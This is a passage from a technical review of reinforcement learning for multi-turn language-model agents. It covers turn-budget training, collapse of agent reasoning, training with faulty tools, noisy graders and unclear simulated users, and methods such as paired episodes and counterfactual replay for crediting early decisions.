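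Training that never includes a second attempt has the opposite effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, tested a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer mathematics problems in a single attempt. In about 70% of cases where it failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time. Training models over several turns, with "try again" as the only feedback after a wrong answer, raised multi-turn success by up to 14% and preserved performance on the first attempt.

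That last result differs from the decline in step quality that Zhu and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tasks and algorithms, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that learning to recover doesn't have to make first attempts worse. Liu and colleagues also tried giving later correct answers less reward, which makes a good first attempt more valuable.

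### Plausible actions and unlikely episodes

A trained agent can succeed more often even if each of its actions is one the starting model might have taken. Zhu and colleagues examined this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. For each action, they summed the negative log-probabilities that the starting model gave to its tokens, so higher values mean less likely actions. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. By this measure, the starting model typically gave the trained model's actions about a seventh of the probability it gave its own.

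These differences multiply over an episode. A factor of seven at each of 20 turns makes the whole sequence about 10¹⁷ times less likely. Zhu and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 for the trained model's successful episodes, so the trained model gave those episodes about 10⁹⁹ times the probability the starting model did. The logarithm was about 26 for the starting model's successes. A large gap remained when they compared episodes of similar length.

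These probabilities suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a successful episode. This could explain why trained models solved more tasks than their starting models even when both got up to 128 attempts at each one. But the single-action figures exclude the model's reasoning and the whole-episode figures include it, so some of the gap may come from changes in how the model reasons. The probabilities are also for exact wordings, and the starting model could carry out the same plan in many other words, so a factor of 10⁹⁹ is a poor measure of how much less likely it is to succeed.

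### Results with fewer turns

If training mainly improves recovery, it should help less when agents have few turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested agents with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum number of turns and told them how many they had left. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter models solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Turns allowed | Starting model | Standard GRPO | BudgetMix GRPO |
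|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Standard GRPO improved every result when agents had all their turns, but improved none and lowered three when they had only a quarter of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate with a quarter of the turns fell even further on DeepCoder-MT, from 42.8% to 31.5%. The tight limit didn't make these tasks impossible, since an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task in a single turn.

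These losses may have other causes. Varied attempts raise the chance that at least one of eight succeeds, so a model whose attempts become more alike can score lower even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. The standard training runs also always used the full budget, so the trained models had not been trained on prompts that allow only a few turns.

The last column shows *BudgetMix*, Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy. For each group of episodes, the trainer picks a turn limit at random between 10% and 100% of the maximum and states it in the prompt. An agent that hasn't succeeded when its turns run out gets a reward of zero. Nothing else about the training changes.

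Early mistakes lower the success rate more under BudgetMix because the agent often has few turns to repair them. Suppose a careful first program passes 50% of the time and a hasty one 30%, and each revision fixes a failing program with probability 0.3. With one turn, the decision effect of writing the careful program is 0.20. With ten turns, it falls to 0.20 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.008. If the turn limit is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, the average effect is 0.065, about eight times as large as with ten turns in every episode.

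With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix beat standard training by an average of 7.5 percentage points across both model sizes and three training algorithms. The average lead was 5.3 points with half the turns and 4.0 with three quarters. With all the turns, the two methods performed about equally. Step quality stayed level or rose slightly during BudgetMix training. On FrozenLake, the average step reward ended about 0.1 higher than with standard training.

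### Rewards for single steps

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve early steps with more detailed feedback. When they rewarded each move in FrozenLake according to its exact value, the trained agent kept its advantage even with few turns. PPO and GiGPO also helped there, bringing the 4-billion-parameter model to about 38% with a quarter of the turns, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. GiGPO was less successful at 8 billion parameters, where it scored only 2.7 points higher than GRPO with a quarter of the turns and 6.5 points lower with all of them.

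On BFCL, neither GiGPO nor PPO improved much on GRPO under tight limits. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model solved 2.5% of tasks after GRPO, 3.4% after GiGPO and 4.2% after PPO. BudgetMix with GRPO reached 8.5%, so higher scores were possible. BFCL has no exact measure of how good a step is. Zhu and colleagues used a strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as a judge, but its step rewards weren't consistently good.

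### Are early decisions hidden or unimportant?

These results fit the idea that outcome training teaches little about early decisions, but they don't show that noise is the reason, because Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the randomness of the environment. In their version of FrozenLake, every move has a predictable result, and DeepCoder-MT grades programs by running fixed tests. Most of the randomness in these episodes therefore came from the agent's own sampling.

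Early decisions may matter little when an agent has plenty of turns. On FrozenLake, a step in the wrong direction uses two of the agent's 70 turns, one to make it and one to undo it, unless the agent falls into a hole. With so many spare turns, Δ can be close to zero.

The BudgetMix results support this explanation, since steps improved when mistakes mattered more. But shorter episodes also have fewer other turns that add noise, so BudgetMix should help even if the problem is that noise hides the signal. Measuring Δ directly, by forcing the first action and keeping all the turns available, would distinguish the two explanations.

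Another problem with the FrozenLake grades is that they assume perfect play after each move, while training rewards moves that work for an imperfect agent. The grades also include a discount of 0.95 per turn. Without it, all moves from which the agent could still reach the goal in time would get the same grade. The grades therefore largely measure how direct a route is, while GRPO's reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal.

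Suppose an agent falls into a hole on 5% of the moves it makes beside one. A six-move route with four such moves succeeds 81% of the time, while a ten-move route that stays away from holes always succeeds. Training should favor the longer route, even though the shorter one gets a better grade. Part of the apparent decline on FrozenLake could therefore be a sensible preference for safer routes. GiGPO improved step grades there, but Zhu and colleagues ran it with the same discount of 0.95, so its training also favored short routes. The grading can't easily explain the results after errors, though, because the GRPO-trained model got better grades there under the same grading.

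On DeepCoder-MT, a program that fails many tests can still be useful if the results show where the bug is. An agent with nine attempts left may benefit from submitting a rough program early, even though this lowers its step grade.

### Measurements from other studies

In single written responses, outcome training can change the first decision most. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each token, they gave both versions of each model the same preceding text and measured how much their predictions differed. The difference peaked within the first two tokens and was small after that.

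When Wang and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B without reinforcement learning begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The word helped only when it came early. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23% to 30%, which was worse than not inserting it.

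This result agrees with the gradient formula. If the opening works equally well when the model chooses it, answers with other openings are right about 36% of the time, so Δ is about 0.42. With *p* = 0.14, *p*(1 − *p*)Δ is about 0.05, the same as for the lamp question. The same opening also helps on many problems, so evidence about it builds up quickly. Outcome training can therefore change an early decision if the decision has a large effect and the starting model already tries the better option fairly often.

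In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO and tested it on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77 questions and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better, with 36.3% correct compared with 33.5% for the trained model.

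Unlike the agents Zhu and colleagues tested, these agents gained almost nothing from searching more than twice, before or after training. The questions need only two searches, so the agents may have had little left to fix in extra turns.

Two tests of what training changed in the search agent had different results. Under the starting model, the trained model's reasoning had a higher perplexity than its search queries (3.08 versus 2.07), which suggests that training mainly changed how the agent used the search results. But when Zhai and colleagues combined one model's searches with the other's final reasoning, the trained model's searches raised accuracy by 1.8 points and its reasoning by 1.3. Both gains are well within the test's sampling error of about 4 points.

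*TurnOPD* (2026) provides indirect evidence about where search episodes go wrong. It studies a form of distillation in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions on episodes the student produced. In a search task with several linked steps, the student differed more from the teacher in failed episodes than in successful ones, mostly in the early turns. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the pattern mostly reversed. The result for search suggests that early mistakes can decide an episode, but it doesn't show whether outcome training corrects them.

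Early turns may also be hard to adjust separately. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to keep trying different actions, on tasks with more than 30 turns. Making the bonus larger in early turns and smaller in late ones hardly changed the entropy of either. They attribute this to the model weights that all turns share, although the change in the bonus may also have been too small to have much effect.

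### Agents that repeat themselves

Outcome training can also make agents worse at every turn of an episode. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of this problem in *RAGEN*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a slippery version of FrozenLake in which moves can go in an unintended direction. Episodes lasted at most five turns. On several tasks, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Their reasoning, varied at first, was reduced to a few fixed phrases, a pattern the paper calls the "Echo Trap".

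Warning signs usually appeared before training collapsed. In one PPO run on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed or prevented the collapse. In PPO runs on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

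The agents' reasoning also got shorter on Sokoban, falling from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Agents trained without reasoning often did about as well there as those trained with it. Some agents got high rewards even when their reasoning described things that weren't in the environment.

A year later, the same group (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) revised its account in *RAGEN-2*. They found that an agent's reasoning can look varied while hardly depending on the task, which they call "template collapse". In the shop example, the agent might word its first response differently each time but always ask which item the customer means, even when she has given the item number. Entropy, which the earlier work used as a warning sign, can fail to reveal this collapse. Across training runs, entropy correlated weakly and negatively with success (−0.11 to −0.14), while a measure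 of how closely the reasoning depended on the task correlated positively (+0.39).

The proposed explanation is a weak reward signal. When all attempts at a task score about the same, the gradient from the reward is small, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still push the model just as hard. In a test of this explanation using separately trained Sokoban agents, success was 21.1% for the agent trained on the quarter of tasks with the most variation in reward and 11.0% for the agent trained on the quarter with the least.

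*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained on BFCL suddenly began to produce little more than the markers that open a tool call and end a turn. Training had made these markers far too likely, but the agent could still use tools when the prompt called for a different format. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse but lowered performance on unfamiliar formats and content.

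In the RAGEN-2 runs, by contrast, agents kept following the required format almost perfectly while their reasoning depended less and less on the task, a failure called template collapse. A test for valid tool calls would catch the failure Hao and colleagues describe but miss template collapse, so the two need different checks.

RAGEN-2 also varied the randomness of FrozenLake from 0% to 100%, which Zhu and colleagues did not do. As randomness increased, agents succeeded less often and their reasoning depended less on the task. Selecting tasks with varied rewards helped at up to 50% randomness, but the benefit disappeared at 80% to 100%, where much of the variation came from luck. The test measured whole episodes, so it doesn't show whether early decisions suffered more than late ones.

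## Training with faulty tools, unpredictable users and unreliable graders

Most of the experiments so far did not vary the environment's randomness. Several studies from 2026 did so deliberately, by making tools fail, simulated customers communicate unclearly or graders make mistakes. The noise hid how the agent's choices changed the score, but it also put the agent in situations it would not otherwise have learned to handle.

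### Tool failures at known rates

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent uses six search tools to plan a trip that fits a budget and other requirements. Their 3-billion-parameter model first imitated a stronger model's 1,198 successful episodes, averaging 9.2 tool calls each. Outcome training with reliable tools then raised the share of the 1,000 test tasks it completed from 12.2% to 48.2%. The reward came only at the end of each episode, with one point if the plan broke no commonsense rules, one if it met all the user's requirements, and a third if it did both.

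Wu and colleagues then trained the same model with tools that sometimes failed and tested it with tools that worked. Each training call had a fixed chance, between 0% and 10%, of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. Failure rates of up to 5% changed the final success rate only slightly. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final success rate and the scores for commonsense rules and user requirements all clearly fell.

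If each call has a 10% chance of failing, an agent that makes nine calls has a 61% chance of at least one failure, compared with 37% if the rate is 5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to a shortage of successful episodes to learn from. As a worst case, suppose any failure ruins the plan and all tasks are equally hard. A 10% failure rate would then reduce the agent's initial success rate from 12.2% to 4.7%, and the share of groups of eight with at least one success from 65% to 32%.

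The failures may also have made the remaining comparisons between episodes noisier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Because the test tools never failed, it can't show whether the agents learned to handle failures, for example by retrying a failed search.

### Luck share

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores came from the environment. A 2-billion-parameter agent handled customer requests in a simulated back office, where it could look up orders, change addresses, issue refunds and arrange shipments. A program compared the final database with the correct one.

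In some training runs, a quarter of the tool calls that could fail did. The most common fault was a brief error that a retry might fix. Other faults were rate limits that required the agent to wait, outages that lasted the rest of the episode, out-of-date results and truncated lists. About three quarters of episodes included at least one fault. In other runs the tools worked, but the grader marked 10% of successes as failures.

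Sakib uses the word *schedule* for the random draws that decide which calls fail and whether the grader makes an error. The *luck share* is the fraction of the variance in reward, *R*, that the schedule, ω, explains:

$$\text{luck share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Suppose that in 30% of schedules the shop's order tool breaks permanently, so the lamp request fails whatever the agent does. In the other 70%, the agent passes 60% of the time, as before. Its overall pass rate is 42%, and the variance in reward is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. The expected reward is 0.6 under a good schedule and 0 under a bad one, so the schedule contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.076. The luck share is therefore 0.076 / 0.244 = 0.31.

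Sakib estimated the luck share in the back office by running the agent eight times under each of eight schedules on 16 tasks. Across six runs trained with tool faults, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. In two runs trained without faults, it rose further, to 0.54 and 0.63, when Sakib tested the agents with faulty tools. This is probably because training reduced the agents' own mistakes more than their vulnerability to faults. Environmental luck can therefore account for a larger share of the noise as an agent improves.

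These figures don't measure the luck share in real deployments. An early version of the back office had a luck share of only 0.03, and Sakib changed how the faults worked before the main study. The remaining variance isn't all skill, because it includes the agent's random sampling and differences in how well it copes with the same fault.

### Paired episodes

In ordinary GRPO, each of the eight episodes in a group has its own schedule, so an episode can score higher just because its tools worked. In Sakib's *paired episodes*, all eight share one schedule. If the first attempt to look up a certain order fails in one episode, it fails in every episode that tries it, no matter on which turn. The next group gets a new schedule.

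For two episodes with separate schedules, the difference in reward has a variance of 2Var(*R*). Sharing a schedule removes the part that the schedule explains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i-R_j) = 2\,(1-\text{luck share})\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Pairing therefore makes reward comparisons less noisy whenever the luck share is above zero, and never makes them noisier. In the lamp example, the variance of the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.34.

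Pairing is especially useful for the first decision, where a baseline that tracks the agent's current prospects doesn't help. The group's average reflects faults that are still to come, and it remains a valid baseline because the fault schedule doesn't depend on the agent's choices.

In the lamp example, the broken order tool lowers the decision effect of asking from 0.20 to 0.14, because the choice makes no difference in 30% of episodes. Detecting the effect then takes about 99 episodes per option instead of 48, by the formula used earlier. Pairing lowers this to about 69 but can't restore the original 48, because every episode fails in 30% of the groups and the agent learns nothing from those groups.

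Sakib saw many more uninformative groups with pairing. Under tool faults, 52% to 54% of paired groups had identical scores within the group, compared with about 13% of groups with separate schedules. Some of the score differences lost with pairing were only luck, but others may have contained useful information.

### When pairing makes the update noisier

Less noise in the reward comparisons doesn't guarantee less noise in the gradient. Sakib shows this with a one-step task in which the agent is equally likely to choose the right or the wrong answer, and the grader marks 10% of right answers as wrong. In groups of eight, pairing lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

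A group with four right answers and four wrong ones shows why. With correct grades, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the right answer is 0.25, and each right answer contributes 0.0625. If the grader's errors are independent, the group usually loses none or one of these contributions. If all eight answers share the error, the gradient is 0.25 nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. The average is 0.225 in both cases, but the variance is four times as large when the error is shared.

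Suppose all eight episodes are correct. The true update is zero, but independent grading errors can create a false contrast. If the grader marks one episode wrong, that episode gets a weight of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35 each. (These weights use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the lamp table.) At a 10% error rate, a false contrast should appear in 57% of such groups. Sakib found one in 2,080 of 3,726, or 55.8%. With pairing it never happened, because the grader either accepted all eight episodes or rejected all eight.

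For this kind of grading error, Sakib derives the exact condition under which pairing reduces the variance of the gradient, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2 \;<\; \frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\lVert S_i-\bar S\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the update the group would give with correct grades, *G* is the group size, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if episode *i* truly succeeded and 0 otherwise. *S<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of the log-probability gradients in episode *i*, and *S̄* is the average of *S<sub>i</sub>* over the group. The left side measures the update that a shared error would erase. The right side measures how much the successful episodes' gradients vary, and independent errors turn this variation into noise.

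The condition can also apply to the log-odds of one early choice. For an evenly balanced choice in groups of eight, it holds roughly when Δ is less than three quarters of the pass rate, or below about 0.45 when the pass rate is 60%. Pairing should therefore reduce the noise that grading errors add to weak early decisions, and increase it only for very strong ones.

Sakib also measured the noise in the gradient at eight checkpoints from two training runs. Pairing reduced the gradient's variance by 21% to 30% under grading errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults. When the calculation included GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the trainer's correction weights, pairing still reduced the variance in 15 of 16 comparisons. Sakib added up the gradients from all turns, so these measurements don't show how much the noise fell at turn 1.

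### Whether pairing improved learning

The table shows average success rates after 19,200 training episodes, judged by the true result. There were two runs without noise and three for each other condition. The "new faults" are kinds that never occurred in training, such as a change that goes through even though the tool reports a timeout. In the recovery test, the first attempt at every database change fails and nothing else goes wrong.

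| Training | Working tools | 10% faults | 25% faults | New faults | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 89.9% | 80.3% | 56.4% | 77.0% | 56.8% |
| Tool faults, separate schedules | 86.5% | 79.5% | 61.8% | 77.2% | 68.7% |
| Tool faults, paired | 87.8% | 82.1% | 66.8% | 79.5% | 72.2% |
| Grading errors, separate | 88.0% | 78.1% | 56.6% | 76.4% | 55.7% |
| Grading errors, paired | 89.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

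At the fault rate used in training, agents trained with pairing succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for agents trained without it. The agents trained with pairing did better in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 percentage points.

Sakib registered the main criterion before all but one of the runs. It required the paired agents to lead by at least 3 percentage points on a validation set, averaged over the whole of training, and to be ahead in every comparison. Under tool faults, they led by 3.7 points on average but trailed by 0.2 points in one comparison, so they missed the criterion. Under grading errors, they also missed it, with an average lead of only 0.3 points.

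Three comparisons are too few to settle whether pairing makes agents learn faster. The 95% interval for the lead under tool faults runs from −0.4 to +7.8 points. Repeating one of the grading-error runs on different hardware changed its average by 5 points, more than either lead. The case that pairing reduces noise is therefore stronger than the case for faster learning.

### Grading errors that do little harm

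Agents trained with a 10% grading error rate did almost as well on working tools as agents trained with correct grades. One reason is that the errors didn't depend on what the agent had done. Marking 10% of successes as failures multiplies the effect of every decision by 0.9, so the 0.20 effect in the lamp example becomes 0.18 and asking is still the better choice. Detecting the effect takes about 61 episodes per option instead of 48.

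If a grader also passes some failures, the factor becomes one minus the sum of the two error rates. A grader that rejects 30% of successes and accepts 30% of failures would leave only 40% of each effect, and one that makes each error half the time would be no more informative than a coin flip. Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are more dangerous. For example, the fixed wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied rewarded particular mistakes every time.

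### Learning to recover from faults

Training with tool faults made the agents better at recovering from errors. In the recovery test, agents trained with faults succeeded 68.7% of the time with separate schedules and 72.2% with pairing, compared with 56.8% for agents trained without noise. The test requires little more than noticing a failed change and trying again. The result matches the earlier finding by Zhu, Jin and colleagues that outcome training improves recovery from errors more than it improves ordinary steps.

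A brief tool fault, like a failed program, gives the agent a decision that comes up often and has a large effect on the outcome. An outage that lasts for the rest of the episode may leave the agent no useful choice, in which case it makes the outcome depend more on luck without teaching the agent anything.

When tools worked, the agents trained with faults scored 2 to 3 points lower on average than agents trained without noise. All six scored below both agents trained without noise, though the smallest gap was only 0.3 points. Faults may have obscured other choices during training, or the agents may have learned habits that help only when tools fail.

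Without pairing, training with faults gave no advantage on new kinds of fault or when only 10% of calls failed. So an agent can learn to retry a failed request without becoming much better at handling unreliable tools in general.

### Unpredictable users

Users add a different kind of randomness, because an unclear request can make an early question more useful. If every customer in training names the exact lamp she wants, asking which one she means has no benefit, so outcome training gives the agent no reason to ask. Asking starts to help when some customers say only "the cheaper one". It helps less if the customer later changes her mind, because her first answer is then less useful.

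In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with faulty tools and difficult simulated users. Some users made ambiguous requests, some changed their minds or contradicted themselves, and others added irrelevant details. The underlying task stayed the same, so the agent could still succeed. The tools sometimes failed or returned incomplete, misleading or redundant results.

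They added the noise gradually. Training began with users who communicated clearly and tools that worked. When the agent's success rate with a given kind of noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, the trainer made that noise more severe and more common. At most half of the 64 episodes for each task were noisy.

The trainer also compared each episode only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. If clean episodes passed 60% of the time and noisy ones 30%, a shared average of 45% would reward the agent for getting an easy episode. Separate averages remove that luck, as pairing does, but two noisy episodes can still have different faults.

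Chen and colleagues tested the agents on *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which adds unclear users and faulty tools to existing agent tasks. The table shows the average success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every episode | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy episodes, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
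| Clean and noisy episodes, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise to every training episode almost erased the benefit of training, even on clean tasks. Mixing clean and noisy episodes worked much better. Raising the difficulty gradually added only 1.5 points on the noisy test. Across all six types of task, the full method beat the same algorithm trained without noise by an average of 3.8 points on noisy tests and 1.3 on clean ones. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points.

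One language model played the user in training and a different one did in the tests, so the agents hadn't just learned one simulator's habits. But no real customers took part. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from difficult users, because the noisy episodes and the tests included faulty tools too. Another language model supplied the rewards in training, and its errors may have added more noise.

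Training with noise changed how the agents worked. On noisy shop tasks, the smaller agent made 11.4 tool calls per episode when trained with noise and 13.7 when trained without it, and its output was about twice as long after training with noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that clearer, more detailed responses reduced the need for further calls. The longer responses may have included more questions to the customer, but the comparison covered only tokens and tool calls, so it doesn't show whether the agent became more likely to ask a question at turn 1.

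### Why noise helps in some studies and hurts in others

The starting model's success rate may explain part of the difference between the studies. Before training, Sakib's agent completed about 81% of validation tasks with working tools and about 53% with faults, so it had many successes to learn from even when a quarter of calls failed. Wu and colleagues' agent completed only 12.2% of its test tasks before training. Chen and colleagues' smaller model started at 2% to 35% on clean tasks, depending on the task type. Both probably had fewer successes to learn from. The studies also differ in model size, tasks and algorithms, so this is only a plausible explanation.

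It also matters whether the agent can do anything about the noise. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* describes agents that learned Pac-Man either with or without ghosts that teleported at random. The agents trained without this noise later did better, even in games where the ghosts were more likely to move up and down than sideways. The researchers call this the "indoor training effect" and found that it was linked to how the agents explored the game. These agents were not language models, but the result shows that training under harsher conditions doesn't always make an agent more robust. A random teleport gives the agent less to learn from than a failed tool call that it can retry.

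A developer who wants an agent to cope with faults should therefore train it with faults it can recover from, and include enough episodes without faults for it to succeed regularly. If every episode is difficult, the agent may not learn to recover or to do the task.

### The gradient at each turn

None of these studies measured the gradient separately for early and late turns. Wu et al. and Chen et al. compared final success rates. Sakib came closest, but measured gradient noise over whole episodes, so it is unclear whether pairing reduced the noise mainly at turn 1, mainly at turn 15, or equally at both.

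The data for such a test would be easy to collect, because an episode's total gradient is the sum of the gradients at its turns. An experimenter could record each turn's gradient separately and compare its average and spread at several fault rates. If later random events obscure the effects of early decisions, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio should fall more at turn 1 than at late turns as faults become more common.

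The three studies also didn't measure the effect of an early decision at different fault rates. Faults can hide a useful choice or make it less useful, and in the lamp example the broken order tool did both. Twin episodes, covered in the next section, are one way to isolate the effect of a single decision.

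## Methods that separate an early decision from later luck

Running more episodes can average out the luck that follows a first decision, but detecting a small effect can take tens of thousands of episodes. Researchers have therefore looked for clearer comparisons, mostly by making the two sides more alike.

### Comparing actions from the same situation

GiGPO compares whole episodes, as GRPO does, but also compares single steps. When several attempts at a task reach the same observation, such as the same page of a web shop, it groups the steps taken from there and compares the discounted rewards that followed. The trainer adds the result to the episode's GRPO weight. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO, and on 75.2% and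 66.1% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO needs no extra episodes, but it needs observations to recur, which they do more often in a simulated household than in a conversation. It also ignores how the agent reached the observation, so it may compare an agent that has already questioned the customer with one that hasn't.

Other methods create matching situations by returning to an earlier point in an episode. In *tree rollouts*, several continuations branch from that point, and the trainer compares how they end. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs fresh continuations from just before and just after a turn and credits the turn with the change in their average score. In the lamp example, the advantage of asking is 0.10. Reducing the standard error to half that size would take about 180 continuations from each of the two points.

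In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) run just one alternative per decision. They trained agents to fix software in sandboxes that can return to a saved state. After each episode, the trainer goes back to as many as four decisions, makes the agent take a different action at each one and lets it finish. The original action's credit is the original episode's score minus the replay's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a 14-billion-parameter agent solved 41.7% of tasks after this training, compared with 36.7% after GRPO with the same running time.

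Replay only works if the trainer can restore the situation faithfully. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that gave consistent results in three reruns. Zhang warns that feeding the old text back to a model doesn't restore the database or any other hidden state, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much their results differ.

None of these methods adds much at turn 1. All attempts at a task begin with the same observation, so GiGPO's group for that step contains the episodes that GRPO already compares. A replay from turn 1 is another episode from the same prompt. Replaying every lamp episode with the other opening would raise the signal-to-noise ratio for asking by a factor of about √2, as would running twice as many ordinary episodes.

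The methods can still help a first decision indirectly. Assigning credit more accurately to later turns reduces the noise those turns add to the shared weights. By Pernot and Retault's ρ<sup>−1/2</sup> law, this reduction matters most when few turns are critical.

### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Suppose the agent asks a good question at turn 1, types the wrong item number at turn 18 and fails. The trainer replays the episode with a guess in place of the question, and this time the agent types the number correctly and passes. The comparison favors guessing only because the agent mistyped the number in the first episode.

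*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replaying the later luck as well. Its method, TWICE, trains agents that answer questions with a search tool. The tool searches a fixed set of documents and a fixed rule grades the answers, so all the luck in an episode comes from the agent's own sampling.

To control that luck, the sampler adds a random number ξ to the model's score ℓ for every possible next token *v*, and picks the token with the highest total:

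$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \left[\frac{\ell(v)}{\text{temperature}} + \xi(v)\right]$$

If ξ follows a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The same model with the same text and the same ξ always picks the same token. TWICE then works as follows:

1. The agent completes an ordinary episode. Every set of random numbers has an address, made up of the episode, the turn, the line and the position in the line.
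2. The trainer chooses a decision, and the model writes an alternative to it with new random numbers.
3. The agent continues from the alternative with the original random numbers for all later turns. Because positions start again at each turn and line, a longer or shorter alternative doesn't put the rest of the episode out of step.
4. The trainer subtracts the score of this "twin" from the original score. With pass/fail scores, the difference is 1, 0 or −1.
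5. The trainer rescales the difference and adds it to the GRPO weight of every token in that turn.

In the lamp example, an agent that guesses at turn 1 will often make the same typing error at turn 18 if it gets the same random numbers there. Both episodes then fail, so the question gets a twin credit of zero, though it still gets its negative GRPO weight. If the alternative matches the original word for word, the credit is zero and the trainer doesn't need to run the twin. The share of identical alternatives grew from 5.2% to 29.4% during training, as the agent became more certain of its choices.

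The credit estimated from a twin is correct on average, even when the two episodes soon diverge. Each twin on its own is an ordinary sample of how the agent behaves after the alternative decision, so the expected difference in outcome equals the advantage. Sharing the random numbers changes only the noise in the estimate.

### From 1/Δ² to 1/Δ

If the two sides of a lamp pair have independent luck, asking passes and guessing fails in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs. Guessing passes and asking fails in another 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. These *reversals* favor the worse option and are due to luck alone. If the two sides share their luck perfectly, asking passes whenever guessing does, so it wins 20% of pairs, loses none and ties the rest.

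Let *r* be the chance of a reversal and *D* the difference between the scores in a pair. The variance of *D* and the number of pairs at which Δ equals two standard errors are

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\Delta+2r-\Delta^2, \qquad n=\frac{4\,(\Delta+2r-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

With independent luck, *r* stays near *m*(1 − *m*) as Δ shrinks, so *n* grows as 1/Δ². Without reversals, *n* is 4(1 − Δ)/Δ, which grows only as 1/Δ. The table assumes a pass rate of about 50%.

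| Decision effect | Pairs needed, independent luck | Shared luck, no reversals | Shared luck, 5% reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 16 | 26 |
| 0.061 | about 540 | about 60 | about 170 |
| 0.0074 | about 37,000 | about 540 | about 7,800 |

Surio and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, the number of pairs needed grows as 1/Δ when the chance of a reversal is at most Δ. If reversals stay at 5% while Δ shrinks, the number grows as 1/Δ² again, but it is still several times smaller than with independent luck.

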